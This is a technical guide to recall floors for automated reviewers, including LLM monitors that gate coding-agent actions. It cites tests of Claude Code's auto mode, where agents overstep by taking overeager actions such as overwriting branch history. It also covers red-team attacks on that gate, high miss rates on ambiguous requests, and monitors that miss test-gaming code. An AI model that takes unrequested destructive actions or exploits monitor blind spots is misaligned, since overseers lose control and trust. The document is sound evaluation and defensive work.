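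When the pipeline falls below its recall floor, the first thing to examine is the correct flags that the second stage dropped. In most of the misses Anthropic studied, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. In one case, a user said "Clean up the PR", and the reviewer took this as permission to overwrite the branch's history. One possible fix is to let the second stage drop a flag only if it can point to words that authorise that specific action. Anthropic says it has tried to solve the problem through the prompt but hasn't found a version whose benefits outweigh its drawbacks.

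Another option is to change what the reviewer can see. Auto mode's reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, which might sway it toward approval. When Anthropic added the explanations and the results of the actions, the reviewer did worse on the overeager cases. When Anthropic showed it only the actions, the reviewer had its lowest miss rate but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. That version would be a good starting point for the search loop above if no other version met the recall floor.

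False alarms also do less harm if the system recovers from them well. A blocked agent gets the reason for the denial and an instruction to find a safer way, so a false alarm usually leads to just one retry. That makes a stricter second stage tolerable, at least until repeated blocks bring the user back in. Anthropic's published test can show that a version meets a recall floor of .90 on overeager actions only if that version misses at most one of the 52.

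## How a recall floor goes wrong

A team can choose a sensible floor, test every version against it, and still end up with a worse reviewer. Sometimes a version passes the test even though its true recall is below the floor. Other times it meets the floor but gets worse in a way the floor doesn't measure.

### Spent slack

Suppose a reviewer has a recall of .95 and the team sets a floor of .90 as a safety minimum. A search for fewer false alarms will then tend to lower recall to .90, which doubles the number of missed defects from 5 in every 100 to 10.

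Whether this is a failure depends on what the team meant by the floor. On the bell curves fitted earlier to reviewers A and B, lowering recall from .95 to .90 at a base rate of 10% adds 5 misses per 1,000 changes and removes about 40 false alarms. That is fine if the team chose the trade knowingly, but it is a problem if the team picked .90 because it never expected recall to get near it, and so never considered the trade.

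The sign of a recall floor going wrong is a slow decline in recall across releases. For example, recall goes from .95 to .94, .92 and .91 while false alarms fall, then levels off just above the floor. Every release passes, so no single one raises concern.

The remedy is to also limit how much recall a new version can lose. It must stay above .90 and lose no more than, say, two points against a fixed reference version. Checking for a loss that small takes many defects. In the earlier example, a five-point margin needed about 310, and a two-point margin would need nearly 2,000. An easier substitute is to run the new and current versions on the same defects and have someone read the ones that only the current version catches. These may turn out to be mostly one kind of bug, which the difference in recall wouldn't reveal.

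Raising the floor to the highest recall that any version has ever scored rewards luck. Suppose ten versions each have a true recall of .95, and the team tests each on 100 defects. If the results are independent, there is a 72% chance that at least one version scores .98 or higher. With .98 as the new floor, an equally good version has only a 12% chance of passing. The team should instead set the floor by running one particular version again alongside each candidate.

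### Lucky passes

A version of the reviewer with a true recall of .85 should fail a floor of .90. But if the test has 40 defects and the team looks only at observed recall, the version passes whenever it misses four or fewer, which happens 26% of the time. If the team tests ten such versions and their results are independent, there is a 95% chance that at least one passes, and the team will release it.

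| Rule for passing | A version with recall .85 passes | At least one of ten such versions passes | A version with recall .95 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 4 misses on 40 defects (observed recall .90) | 26% | 95% | 95% |
| No misses on 40 defects (lower bound above .90) | 0.2% | 1.5% | 13% |
| At most 11 misses on 179 defects (lower bound .90) | under 0.1% | under 1% | 81% |

The third column assumes that the ten versions pass or fail independently, but versions tested on the same defects will tend to miss the same ones. If their verdicts were identical, the chance that at least one passes the observed floor would be 26%, the same as for a single version, so the real figure is between 26% and 95%. If the 40 defects happen to be easy, several bad versions will pass together, and their agreement will look like confirmation that they are good.

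If the winning version passed by luck, its recall drops when the team runs it on fresh defects, and the drop tends to be larger the more versions the team tried. Using the lower confidence bound prevents most lucky passes, but the table shows that with only 40 defects, it also rejects a version with a recall of .95 about 87% of the time.

Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed from the Start*, ran into the same problem with a system that saves computing by stopping language-model agents early when their attempts look doomed. After each of the first six rounds, a small scorer predicts whether the attempt will fail, in most cases from the model's internal activations. Recall here means the share of eventually successful attempts that the system allows to finish. Stopping one of these is a miss, and letting a doomed attempt continue is the counterpart of a false alarm.

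They searched 46,656 combinations of strictness settings for the one that saved the most computing while keeping recall on validation data at least .02 above the floor. Then they measured its recall on separate test data. They repeated this on 20 random splits of the same 800 attempts at a text-based crafting game. With a floor of .97, one scorer met the floor in all 20 test runs, another fell short in 3, and a third in 4. In every run that fell short, validation recall was at least .991. In the worst run, recall was 1.000 on the validation data and .957 on the test data.

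Some of these shortfalls may be noise, since they were small and the test data are also a sample. But they occurred even with a safety margin. Without one, up to 12 of the 20 runs fell below the floor, depending on where the floor was, and with a margin of .01, up to 8 still did. Adding a margin of .02 reduced the computing saved by about one percentage point at a floor of .90 and about ten points at .95. Average recall didn't reveal the problem, since all three scorers averaged at least .985 on the test data at the .97 floor. But a team releases only one version, which can fall below the floor even when the average over 20 searches is above it.

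Ruan and colleagues also offer a stricter option, which is to freeze the chosen settings and calculate a lower bound once on new data. The bound remains valid however many combinations the search tried. The new data serves the same purpose as the final cases in the gated search loop described earlier, and both methods require previously unused defects.

### Recall bought with false alarms

A reviewer that flags everything has a recall of 1 and meets any floor, and real reviewers can come close to flagging everything. In *Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation* (Xue, 2026), two language models audited records of simulated trading and tool use that contained zero, one or two violations of stated rules. On 100 records with one violation, DeepSeek V4 Pro named it in 92 and GLM-5 in 78, so only DeepSeek would meet a floor of .90 on observed recall. But DeepSeek also reported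 violations in 98 of 100 clean records, compared with 45 for GLM-5. When a record had two violations, DeepSeek named both in 78 of 100 cases, but gave the correct list with nothing extra in only 21.

On an older set of tasks, Xue told the auditor exactly which rule to check. DeepSeek's recall of that violation rose from .300 to .833 and GLM-5's from .317 to .933. Xue doesn't report precision for these runs and says that the gain concerns recall only. DeepSeek could have got from .300 to .833 by reporting the named violation in 76% of the records where it hadn't reported it before, whether or not the violation was there. It may instead have got better at detecting the violation, but we can't tell from recall alone.

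This suggests a simple check for any change that raises recall. Take the old version, with recall r and false-alarm rate f, and flag some of the items it passed at random until recall reaches the new level r′. The false-alarm rate would then be

f + (1 − f) × (r′ − r) ÷ (1 − r)

If the new version's false-alarm rate is no lower than this, the change has achieved nothing that random flagging wouldn't.

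*AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 language models as monitors on 1,505 pairs of responses. In each pair, one response contains misbehavior, such as insecure code or gaming a test, and the other doesn't. Models with lower miss rates tended to have higher false-alarm rates, with a correlation of −.54. The correlation is only moderate, probably because the models differ in ability as well as in strictness, and some beat others on both measures. A team therefore has to measure both rates, because neither reliably predicts the other.

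They also changed the instructions. One version of the prompt required the monitor to quote evidence from the response for anything it flagged, to be conservative, and to report nothing if the evidence was insufficient. GPT-4o-mini's miss rate fell from .36 to .25 with this prompt, but its false-alarm rate rose from .32 to .50. Another version gave the monitor a few labelled examples.

| Prompt for GPT-4o-mini | Recall | False-alarm rate | False-alarm rate if random flagging had given the same recall |
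|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no answer only | .64 | .32 | |
| Quote evidence | .75 | .50 | .53 |
| Labelled examples | .82 | .48 | .66 |

The evidence prompt did barely better than randomly flagging 31% of the responses that the plain prompt had passed. The labelled examples helped much more, though they too raised false alarms by half. For Qwen3-14B, though, the evidence prompt lowered the false-alarm rate from .39 to .36. The evidence prompt also asked for categories and severity ratings, so the increase in false alarms may not come from the request for quotations.

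In code review, fuller prompts can do even more damage. When Jin and Chen asked GPT-4o only whether a program met its requirement, it rejected 26.2% of the correct HumanEval programs. When they also asked for an explanation, it rejected 58.5%, and when they asked for an explanation and a fix, 73.2%. Recall rose from 97.6% with the first prompt to 100% with the third. The third prompt caught 4 more of the 164 buggy programs than the first but rejected 77 more of the correct ones, about 19 extra false alarms per extra catch. All three prompts would pass a floor of .95 on observed recall, and a team that chose among them by recall would not pick the first, which raised the fewest false alarms.

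Other models reacted less strongly. Gemini 2.0 Flash went from rejecting 25.6% of the correct programs to rejecting 34.1%. Asking Mistral Small 3.1 for an explanation lowered its false-alarm rate from 35.9% to 31.1% but more than doubled its misses. Across all the models, nearly half of the reasons given for rejecting correct code were claims that the logic was wrong, often without an example to support the claim. Another 14% were requirements that the task never stated.

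A recall figure reported without a false-alarm rate may have been achieved by wrongly flagging more clean items. The obvious remedy is to measure false alarms on clean items every time, and to set a ceiling if the rate matters. This takes little effort because clean items are plentiful. Ignoring false alarms can mean that fewer problems get fixed, even if the reviewer catches more of them, because people stop acting on the flags of a noisy reviewer.

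Jin and Chen also tried to reduce the false alarms. Whenever a model rejected a program and proposed a fix, they ran both the original and the fix on tests, and reversed the rejection if the original passed and the fix either changed nothing or broke something. This cut the average false-alarm rate on HumanEval from 54.8% to 16.3%, while GPT-4o's miss rate rose from 0% to 1.8%. These results probably overstate the gain, because the tests included the benchmark's own, which the correct programs pass. A team with tests that good would normally run them before asking a reviewer.

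### Recall that does not transfer

Tests of Claude Code's auto mode show how much one reviewer's recall can vary. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested it on 128 deliberately ambiguous prompts for maintaining software systems. In each prompt, the user's intent is clear, but the request leaves open which targets are in scope, how far the damage could spread, or how risky the action is. Auto mode's miss rate was 81%.

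| Test of auto mode | Miss rate |
|---|---|
| Synthetic data theft | 5.7% |
| Apollo Research's attacks, after Anthropic had strengthened the reviewer | 7% |
| Dangerous commands planted in testers' sessions | 11% |
| Real overeager actions | 17% |
| Deliberately ambiguous tasks | 81% |

Auto mode changed between some of these tests, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the cases. But those changes are unlikely to explain most of the range from 5.7% to 81%.

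The 17% and the 81% are compatible because they measure different things. Anthropic's 17% is the share of actions users plainly didn't want that auto mode would have let through. The stress test's 81% is how often auto mode lets an agent go too far when the request doesn't settle how far is too far. Auto mode has to infer permission from what the user wrote, and in most of the misses Anthropic studied, it inferred too much. Requests written to be unclear on this point should produce many more such mistakes. Some of the 81% may also come from actions that auto mode never reviews, such as edits to files inside the project.

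Anthropic measured its published false-alarm rate on production traffic, but its miss rate comes from the 52 overeager actions, which are not a random sample of that traffic. Ji and colleagues mistakenly write that both rates were measured on production traffic. Resilient Cyber's newsletter article *the human in the loop illusion* correctly distinguishes the two.

Neither the 17% nor the 81% is the miss rate in daily use, which depends on the mix. If a share q of all dangerous actions were like those in the stress test and the rest were like Anthropic's 52, recall would be

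.83 × (1 − q) + .19 × q

When q, the share of dangerous actions that are ambiguous, is 5%, recall is just under 80%. When q is 25%, recall is 67%. A team that set a recall floor of 80% and adopted auto mode because of the 83% figure would therefore fall below its floor once q reached 5%.

The warning sign is a large change in recall when the cases come from a new source. The remedy is to attach every floor to a named set of cases and give each important family its own floor. Nobody can check a floor of "recall of at least .80" unless it names the cases, as in "recall of at least .80 on overeager actions". Each family then needs its own defects. Ambiguous requests are especially laborious, because somebody has to decide what the user would have wanted, and reasonable people will disagree.

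New families of attacks are worth developing if they lead to improvements in the reviewer. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked auto mode and shared some of the successful attacks with Anthropic, which strengthened the reviewer mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo then tested the strengthened reviewer on attacks it had withheld. According to Anthropic, auto mode now caught about half of the withheld attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Over the shared and withheld attacks together, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns against taking the 7% as the miss rate on real traffic.

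### Averages that hide a collapse

A single recall floor on all defects protects common defects much better than rare ones. Suppose a test set has 190 minor defects and 10 severe ones, and the floor is an observed recall of .90. A reviewer that catches every minor defect but misses every severe one has a recall of .95, so it passes.

| | Minor defects caught | Severe defects caught | All defects caught |
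|---|---|---|---|
| Current version | 171 of 190 (.90) | 9 of 10 (.90) | 180 of 200 (.90) |
| New version | 181 of 190 (.95) | 2 of 10 (.20) | 183 of 200 (.915) |

The new version passes comfortably and even looks like an improvement, although it misses eight of the ten severe defects.

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to be a better monitor, using 153,581 examples. Its average recall over six groups of test cases rose from .63 to .70, but its recall on code that games its tests fell from .57 to .22. Training the model only on insecure code raised its recall on insecure code from .85 to .997 and lowered its recall on code that games its tests to .10. Training a reviewer on the defects that are easiest to collect can thus make it much worse at catching the others, and its average recall will still be high if the average is weighted toward the easy ones.

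A breakdown by class shows the problem if each class has enough cases. Checking a recall floor of .90 takes at least 29 severe defects, so ten are too few. If 5% of the defects the team collects are severe, it would need to collect about 580 to get 29 severe ones. Looking for severe defects separately, for example in past incidents, takes less work.

Giving severe defects more weight in a single score partly solves the problem. If each severe defect counts as ten minor ones, the recall in the table falls from .90 to .69 and the new version fails. But enough minor catches can still make up for a severe miss, which the team wanted the floor to prevent.

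### Exploited scoring

A recall floor creates an incentive to exploit the rule that decides what counts as a catch. Even if nobody cheats, a team or prompt-rewriting program that keeps the highest-scoring versions of a reviewer will keep ones that benefit from a loose rule.

Vague findings are one way for a reviewer to raise its recall. Jin and Chen checked the explanations that models gave when they correctly rejected a buggy program. On HumanEval, GPT-4o described the right symptom 98.2% of the time but the right type of bug only 59.1% of the time. One symptom category is incorrect output, and a comment that the program "returns wrong results" fits almost any bug. GPT-4o had rejected every buggy program under this prompt, so its recall would be .98 if the matching rule accepted a symptom and .59 if it required the type of bug. The fair figure is probably in between, because the types overlap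 and a comment can be useful without naming the right one.

A reviewer can also raise its measured recall by reporting more findings. Suppose it catches 80% of defects, and each irrelevant comment has a 3% chance of matching the known defect by accident. Adding 20 irrelevant comments to every change would raise its measured recall from .80 to .89. Pooling several runs has a similar effect. When Xue ran DeepSeek three times on the older tasks and counted a violation as caught if any run reported it, recall was .883. It was .500 when at least two runs had to report the violation, and .300 for a single run at a different temperature setting.

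A team can detect both problems by scoring a reviewer's comments on one change against the known defect from another change. Almost none of these pairs should match. If 10% do, the rule is giving credit for comments that have nothing to do with the defect. The team can fix this by crediting only comments that name the actual fault and by limiting how many comments can earn credit. A stricter rule will reject some good comments that use unexpected words, so people need to check a sample of the rejected ones.

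The team can also change the list of defects. Suppose a reviewer catches 85 of 100 defects, and someone reads the 15 misses and removes 6 as too trivial to count. Recall is now 85/94, or .904, and the reviewer passes a floor of .90. All six may be too trivial, but if the same standard would also remove 20 of the defects that the reviewer caught, recall should be 65/74, or .878.

The sign of this problem is that people remove defects from the list after the results come in, and every defect they remove is one the reviewer missed. To prevent this, people should rate the importance of every defect before the test, or at least without seeing the verdicts. In a test with 100 defects and 15 misses, this means rating all 100 defects instead of only the 15 misses.

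Some corrections to an answer key are legitimate. Xue found that some of the older records broke two rules but the key listed only one, so an auditor that correctly reported the other violation lost precision. The way the records had been built showed the error, and Xue re-scored all of the stored responses with the corrected key. This removed the wrongly counted false alarms without turning any miss into a catch. In the trading records, DeepSeek's recall of the main violation still fell from .93 to .30 when the other violation was present.

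### Floors that no version can meet

Sometimes every version of the reviewer falls below the recall floor. This may be because some of the known defects are not real, as Nguyen and colleagues found with the errors they injected into papers. Even a perfect reviewer will appear to miss those defects.

The test may also contain fewer than the 29 defects needed to support a floor of .90. Ruan and colleagues face the same limit and would need 149 successful attempts to support a floor of .98.

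If the labels and the sample size are fine, the team can find out what recall is attainable by running the reviewer several times with the loosest instructions, ignoring false alarms, and counting a defect as caught if any run names it. With Xue's original prompt, GLM-5 reached only .433 in three runs, so adjusting its strictness would probably never have got it to .90. When the prompt named the rule, GLM-5 reached .933 in a single run. The model could therefore meet the floor with a different prompt, though a team that relied on naming rules would have to know in advance which rules to name.

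When no version meets the floor, the search is likely to drift toward flagging everything, or the team will be tempted to lower the floor without telling anyone, so it is better to decide beforehand what to do. In that case, the system built by Ruan and colleagues stops no attempts, which keeps every success but saves no computing. In their test on simulated household tasks, one small model succeeded in only 106 of 477 attempts. With so few successes to calibrate on, the system saved 2% to 4% of the computing. The equivalent for a reviewer is to send every item to a person. That is safe if the people are careful and have the time, and it shows whoever decides whether to keep the floor how much work it creates.

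### Verdicts that flip at the boundary

A version with recall close to the floor can pass one day and fail the next without having changed. Suppose a version catches the same 87 of 100 defects on every run and catches each of another four half the time. Its average recall is .89, just below a floor of .90. It passes if it catches at least three of those four, which it does in 31% of runs. If the team blames each failure on bad luck and allows up to three tries, the version passes 68% of the time.

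Measured recall varies more when a reviewer is tested on new defects than when it is rerun on the same ones. Suppose a version must catch at least 90 of 100 new defects to pass. If its true recall is exactly .90, it will pass 58% of the time, so two such tests will have opposite results about half the time. A team that sees a version pass in March and fail in April may waste weeks looking for a cause.

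The team should fix the number of runs before the test and, if there are several, use their average. It also helps to allow a third verdict of "undecided". With 100 defects and a floor of .90, 4 or fewer misses are good evidence that recall is above the floor, 16 or more are good evidence that it is below, and anything from 5 to 15 is undecided. That range is uncomfortably wide, but using a single cut-off at 10 misses would only hide the uncertainty.

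If the result is undecided, the team needs to test the new version on more defects. It can't add them to the old ones and apply the same rule again, because a second chance to pass makes a lucky pass more likely. It can judge the version on the new defects alone, or plan from the start to check the results twice and allow a 2.5% chance of a wrong pass each time. The current version stays in service until the result is clear, so a team with few defects will sometimes turn down a real improvement.

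## Checking recall after deployment

A false alarm reaches somebody who can complain about it. A miss looks exactly like a correct pass, so nobody notices it until it does damage. Teams therefore tend to collect figures about a working reviewer's flags. In *iCodeReviewer* (2025), for example, programmers on one production line accepted 84% of a security reviewer's comments on C and C++ code and 71% of those on Java. Such rates, like the share of comments that OpenAI's programmers acted on, are evidence about precision but not about recall. Even for precision, the evidence is weak. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) cites a deployment at the manufacturer Beko with 73.8% of automated comments resolved, but closing a comment doesn't prove that anybody repaired the code.

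More data on flagged items wouldn't help. Suppose a reviewer has caught 150 defects and passed 10,000 items that nobody has examined since. Recall could be anywhere from .015, if all the passed items are defective, to 1, if none are. The records on the flagged items are the same in both cases, so no calculation based on them can rule out the lower figure. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) prove this in general in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*. To estimate recall, somebody has to examine items the reviewer passed or make assumptions about them.

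A reviewer that misses defects can thus make a system look better than it is. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) examined an automated check on a deployed agent that takes food and drink orders. In one batch of 100 test conversations, the check reported no failures, while people who read the same conversations confirmed 23 distinct defects. In a set of 220 conversations, the language model behind the check wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125, but the notes had no effect because the pass-or-fail verdict depended only on crashes and a few fixed tests. This was one small company's system, and few others will be so badly designed. But recall after deployment has to be measured on the whole system, including whatever turns a model's remarks into a flag.

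### Sampling items the reviewer passed

The most direct method is to have competent people examine a random sample of passed items. Lawyers who use software to screen documents call this an elusion test. It estimates the elusion rate, which is the share of passed items that the automated reviewer should have flagged.

Suppose the team checks 300 of the 10,000 passed items and finds no defects. By the rule of three, the elusion rate is at most about 1% at 95% confidence, so the 10,000 items could include up to about 100 misses. If the reviewer caught 150 defects, the team can conclude only that recall is at least 150/250, or about .60.

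| Passed items checked | Defects found | Misses still possible | Recall is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 99 | .60 |
| 300 | 1 | 157 | .49 |
| 600 | 0 | 50 | .75 |
| 1,800 | 0 | 17 | .90 |
| 1,800 | 1 | 26 | .85 |

To support a recall floor of .90, the team needs about 1,800 checks that find no missed defects. (The rule of three assumes an unlimited pool. Because the team is checking a sizeable part of a finite pool, about 1,600 would be enough.) Even a good reviewer would usually fail this test. If it had missed only 8 defects, for a recall of .95, there would be about a 20% chance that 1,800 checks found none of them.

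Choosing items cleverly can't avoid most of this work. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show that any procedure with a valid guarantee needs a number of checks roughly proportional to the number of passed items divided by the number of misses to be ruled out, even if it chooses each item based on earlier results. A team can check more of the items that scored just below the threshold and weight the results to allow for that. This gives a better estimate if most misses are near the threshold, but a worse one if most are among the items with the lowest suspicion scores.

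A reviewer with poor recall can also have a low elusion rate if defects are rare. If 1% of items are defective, a reviewer that flags nothing has an elusion rate of 1%. Yang, Lewis and Frieder (2021), in *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review*, describe an "odd fixation" among lawyers on samples of 2,399 documents, which estimate the elusion rate to within two percentage points. In the example above, two points would be 200 missed defects, enough to lower recall to .43.

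The calculation assumes that all 150 catches are real. If people haven't confirmed every flag, the team has to sample the flagged items too. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari give an example with 100,000 sentences, of which a filter flags 30,000. People check 300 of the other 70,000 and find nothing relevant, so the filter missed at most 853 relevant sentences. They check 500 of the flagged sentences and find 100 relevant, so the filter caught at least 4,983. Recall is then at least 4,983 ÷ (4,983 + 853), or .85. Each bound uses half of the 5% allowance for error.

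Even when the sample is random, the people checking it can bias the result by missing defects. If they recognise only half of the defects they see, the 300 clean checks are compatible with about 200 misses, and the bound on recall drops from .60 to .43. That may be realistic. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites a study of Mozilla in which 54% of code reviews failed to identify bugs in the changes they approved. An audit therefore needs more care per item than an ordinary review, including running tests. It also needs a rule for items that the checkers can't decide. Under Relativity's *Review validation statistics*, the documentation for a widely used document review program, a skipped document counts as a relevant one that the search missed, so people can't improve the result by skipping hard cases.

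### Seeding defects into live traffic

Sampling takes a lot of work because nearly every item is clean. If the team plants the defects itself, every case tests recall, and catching 29 out of 29 is enough to support a floor of .90 on defects of that kind. The team usually copies a real change, puts a defect in it, submits it through the normal channel and records what happens. A named person has to make sure the defect never reaches users. For a reviewer of agent actions, the test harness can get a verdict without carrying out the action.

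Because the seeded item goes through the whole system, this method would have exposed the disconnected verdict in the ordering agent on the first day. It is also quick enough to repeat every week. But it measures recall only on the planted defects, and as in offline tests, the choice of defects can determine the result. *EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, planted 60 one-digit slips and 60 conceptual errors, such as a misstated formula, in correct solutions. Four language-model judges flagged at most about a third of the conceptual errors, and the benchmark's automatic checks flagged none of them.

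Each judge in that test also saw the same step without the defect, and a catch counted only if the judge flagged the defective version and not the clean one. Live seeding can do the same by also submitting the change without the planted defect. New seeds are best based on misses that audits and incidents have already uncovered, though a reviewer tuned on those misses will do better on them than on others.

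### Tracing incidents back to the review

When a bug turns up after deployment, the team can find the change that introduced it and look up the reviewer's verdict. This takes little work, and the misses it finds are ones that mattered to somebody. Suppose the reviewer caught 150 bugs in some period, and people later trace 20 others to changes it passed in that period. Its recall for the period is then at most 150/170, or .88, which is below a floor of .90. Finding no such bugs wouldn't show that the reviewer meets the floor, since there may be many that nobody has noticed or traced.

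Recent work looks better than it is because its bugs have had less time to surface. The remedy is to date each bug by the change that caused it, as *Learning from Past Mistakes* (2026) did in a study of one company's defects, and to compare each month's changes at the same age, for example by counting only bugs found within 90 days of the change.

Linking bugs to changes automatically is risky. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) checked how often the author of a change submitted a bug fix to the same repository within a week. The base rate was 45.5%, far too high for every such fix to be evidence of a miss. Fixes followed AI-written changes 5.3 percentage points more often than other changes, but new features also followed them 4.8 points more often, so the people making them were probably busier rather than missing more bugs in review. A team that relies on such links should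 run the same comparison with an outcome that defects can't affect and have somebody read a sample of the links.

### A second reviewer and capture-recapture

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and seeing what share of a second catch has marks. The same method works with two reviewers that examine the same items without seeing each other's findings. Suppose people have confirmed all the findings below.

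| | Second reviewer caught it | Second reviewer missed it |
|---|---|---|
| First reviewer caught it | 100 | 50 |
| First reviewer missed it | 20 | ? |

The first reviewer caught 100 of the 120 defects the second found, so its estimated recall is .83. Both reviewers missed an estimated 50 × 20 ÷ 100 = 10 defects, which brings the estimated total to 180.

This holds only if the second reviewer's catches are no easier for the first reviewer than other defects are. In practice, some defects are hard for every reviewer. If the items also contain 60 defects that neither reviewer can recognise, perhaps because they depend on a business rule that isn't in the code, the table above stays the same. The estimate is still .83, but true recall is 150/240, or .63. Shared blind spots always push the estimate up, and two language models with similar training are likely to have many.

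*Multi-Agent Screening* (Chang and Zhang, 2026) shows that the capture-recapture figure is an upper bound on recall if a defect that one reviewer catches is at least as likely as other defects to be caught by the other. In its hypothetical example, three AI reviewers pick 200 of 1,000 papers, and experts accept 120 of those. From the acceptances alone, the reviewers' recall could be anything from 13% to 100%. But among the good papers that the third reviewer didn't pick, the first two each found 30 that the other missed, and both found another 6. The three reviewers therefore missed at least 30 × 30 ÷ 6 = 150 good papers, so recall is at most 120 ÷ 270 = 44%. The lower limit stays at 13%, because the overlap doesn't rule out that all 800 unpicked papers are good.

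The bound fails if the reviewers specialise. Suppose one looks only for security holes and catches 80 defects, the other looks only for slow code and catches 70, and they have 2 in common. The formula gives 2,800 defects, nearly all of which don't exist. The comparison must cover a single type of defect that both reviewers look for.

A human colleague who already reads every change can serve as the second reviewer at no extra cost. People do notice misses this way. One of the problems listed in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a survey of developers, is that AI comments missed important issues. But colleagues have to write down their findings before they see the automated comments. Otherwise they will tend to agree with those comments, and the overlap will be too large.

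### What document review has learned about stopping

People who search large collections of documents have faced the same problem for decades. In technology-assisted review, software ranks the documents, people read from the top, and their decisions improve the ranking as they go. They want to stop once they have found, say, 70% of the relevant documents, but nobody knows how many there are. Cormack and Grossman, in *Navigating Imprecision in Relevance Assessments on the Road to Total Recall*, cite a study by Blair and Maron in which searchers stopped when they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant documents but had actually found 20%.

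Many stopping rules are based on diminishing returns. The knee method stops when the rate of finding relevant documents falls to a small fraction of the earlier rate, such as a sixth. This often works well, but as Li and Kanoulas (2020) point out in *When to Stop Reviewing in Technology-Assisted Reviews*, it gives no estimate of how many relevant documents remain. The search may have found all the relevant documents, or only the kind that it ranks highly. Similarly, a code reviewer whose catches have become rare may have found all the problems, or only the kind that it can detect.

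Other rules use a random sample. Before the search starts, people read random documents until they have found, say, 10 relevant ones. They hide these labels from the software and count how many of the 10 the search finds by itself. Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021) show in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* that stopping as soon as the share found reaches the target is too early on average. With 10 hidden documents and a target of 50%, the search stops at the fifth, when it has found on average only 5/11, or 45%, of all the relevant documents. This happens because the sample is checked repeatedly and the search stops the first time the share reaches the target.

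Their solution is to work out in advance how many of the hidden documents the search must find. For 95% confidence in a recall of 70%, it must find all 10 of 10, or 78 of 100. The larger sample costs more to label but can make the search much shorter. When the search finds the last of 10 hidden documents, it has found about 91% of the relevant documents on average, compared with 77% when it finds the 78th of 100. Lewis and colleagues found that reading the extra documents is a major expense, and that a larger sample usually lowers the total cost. As with rare defects, it is hard to collect that many relevant documents at random.

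*Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews* (Fletcher and Stevenson, 2026) compared several stopping rules on 135 questions about the accuracy of medical tests. SCAL, shown in the table, estimates the number of relevant documents from a large random sample.

| Stopping rule | Average recall | Share of documents left unread |
|---|---|---|
| Knee method (ratio of 2) | .91 | 75% |
| SCAL, aiming for .70 | .98 | 56% to 60% |
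| Find 3 hidden documents | .999 | 49% |
| Find 5 hidden documents | .999 | 33% |
| Stop when the medical answer is clear | .31 to .42 | 74% to 85% |

Their own rule, in the last row, does not use recall. It stops screening when the estimated accuracy of the medical test is clearly above or below the level that matters to the user. Its conclusions matched those from the full evidence in 93% to 97% of cases, while most of the recall-based rules matched in all or nearly all. Whether 93% to 97% is good enough depends on the decision. The result supports the proposal by Norman and colleagues to stop screening once a review's conclusion is stable.

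A team that does need to certify recall needs a random sample that plays no part in steering the search. People mostly read the documents that the software ranks high, which reveal little about those it ranks low. If the sample were also used to train the ranking, the search would find those documents and similar ones more easily than the rest, making recall look too high. Li and Kanoulas propose a compromise in which the software picks documents at random but favours those it ranks high. Because each document's chance of selection is known, the results can be weighted to give an unbiased estimate of the total number of relevant documents. This makes the search somewhat less efficient, and a team that stops the first time the estimate reaches the target can still stop too early.

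### When to retest

A recall figure applies only to the version of the reviewer and the stream of work it was measured on. A new model or new instructions can change recall suddenly, even if the change was meant to fix something else. When Zhang and colleagues had people review the ordering agent again after a round of fixes, several of the old defects had come back, and the automated check again missed them all. The team should rerun the offline test set and the seeded defects before any such change goes live. If the team rents a model, it should also record the model version with every verdict so it can tell which items a faulty version passed.

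When the mix of work changes, checking recall requires a fresh sample of live items, because the offline set still contains the old mix. The mix can change with a new programming language, a new team, or a switch from human authors to coding agents. A sudden change in the share of items flagged is a good reason to check recall, but recall can also fall while that share stays the same.

Authors also adapt to a reviewer, which can make recall misleading. Suppose 1,000 changes contain 100 defects, and the reviewer catches 90. Authors learn from its comments and stop making 80 of the mistakes it catches. The next 1,000 changes contain 20 defects, and the reviewer catches 10. Recall has dropped from .90 to .50, but 10 defects per 1,000 changes still reach users. If authors instead learn how to get bad changes past the reviewer, misses per 1,000 changes go up. A team should therefore track misses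 per 1,000 changes alongside recall, and avoid replacing a reviewer merely because authors have learned from it.

### When recall falls below the floor

A small audit can leave the verdict undecided, as 300 clean checks do in the running example, so the team needs a separate rule for deciding that the floor has been breached. With 150 catches, a floor of .90 allows at most 16 misses among the 10,000 passed items. If there are 16, a check of 300 items will find two or more of them about 8% of the time and three or more about 1% of the time. A reasonable rule might be:

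1. Each quarter, check 300 of the 10,000 passed items.
2. If there are no defects, carry on, and describe the floor as unconfirmed until enough checks support it.
3. If there are one or two, check another 300 within two weeks. Four or more defects in the 600 count as a breach.
4. If there are three or more in the first 300, treat it as a breach immediately.

A reviewer exactly at the floor would trigger this rule by chance in at most about 2.5% of quarters. The rule mainly detects large drops in recall. If recall had fallen to .60, the first 300 checks would reveal the breach 58% of the time, but if it had fallen to .80, only about 10% of the time. The team can detect smaller drops with seeded defects, as long as the drop affects the kinds of defect it plants.

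The right response depends on why the reviewer missed the defects.

| What the misses have in common | First response |
|---|---|
| They began with a new model or new instructions | Roll back to the previous version |
| They are all of one kind | Have people review that kind of item |
| They scored just below the threshold | Widen flagging, within the false-alarm ceiling |
| The reviewer described the problem but passed the item | Change the rule that turns remarks into flags |

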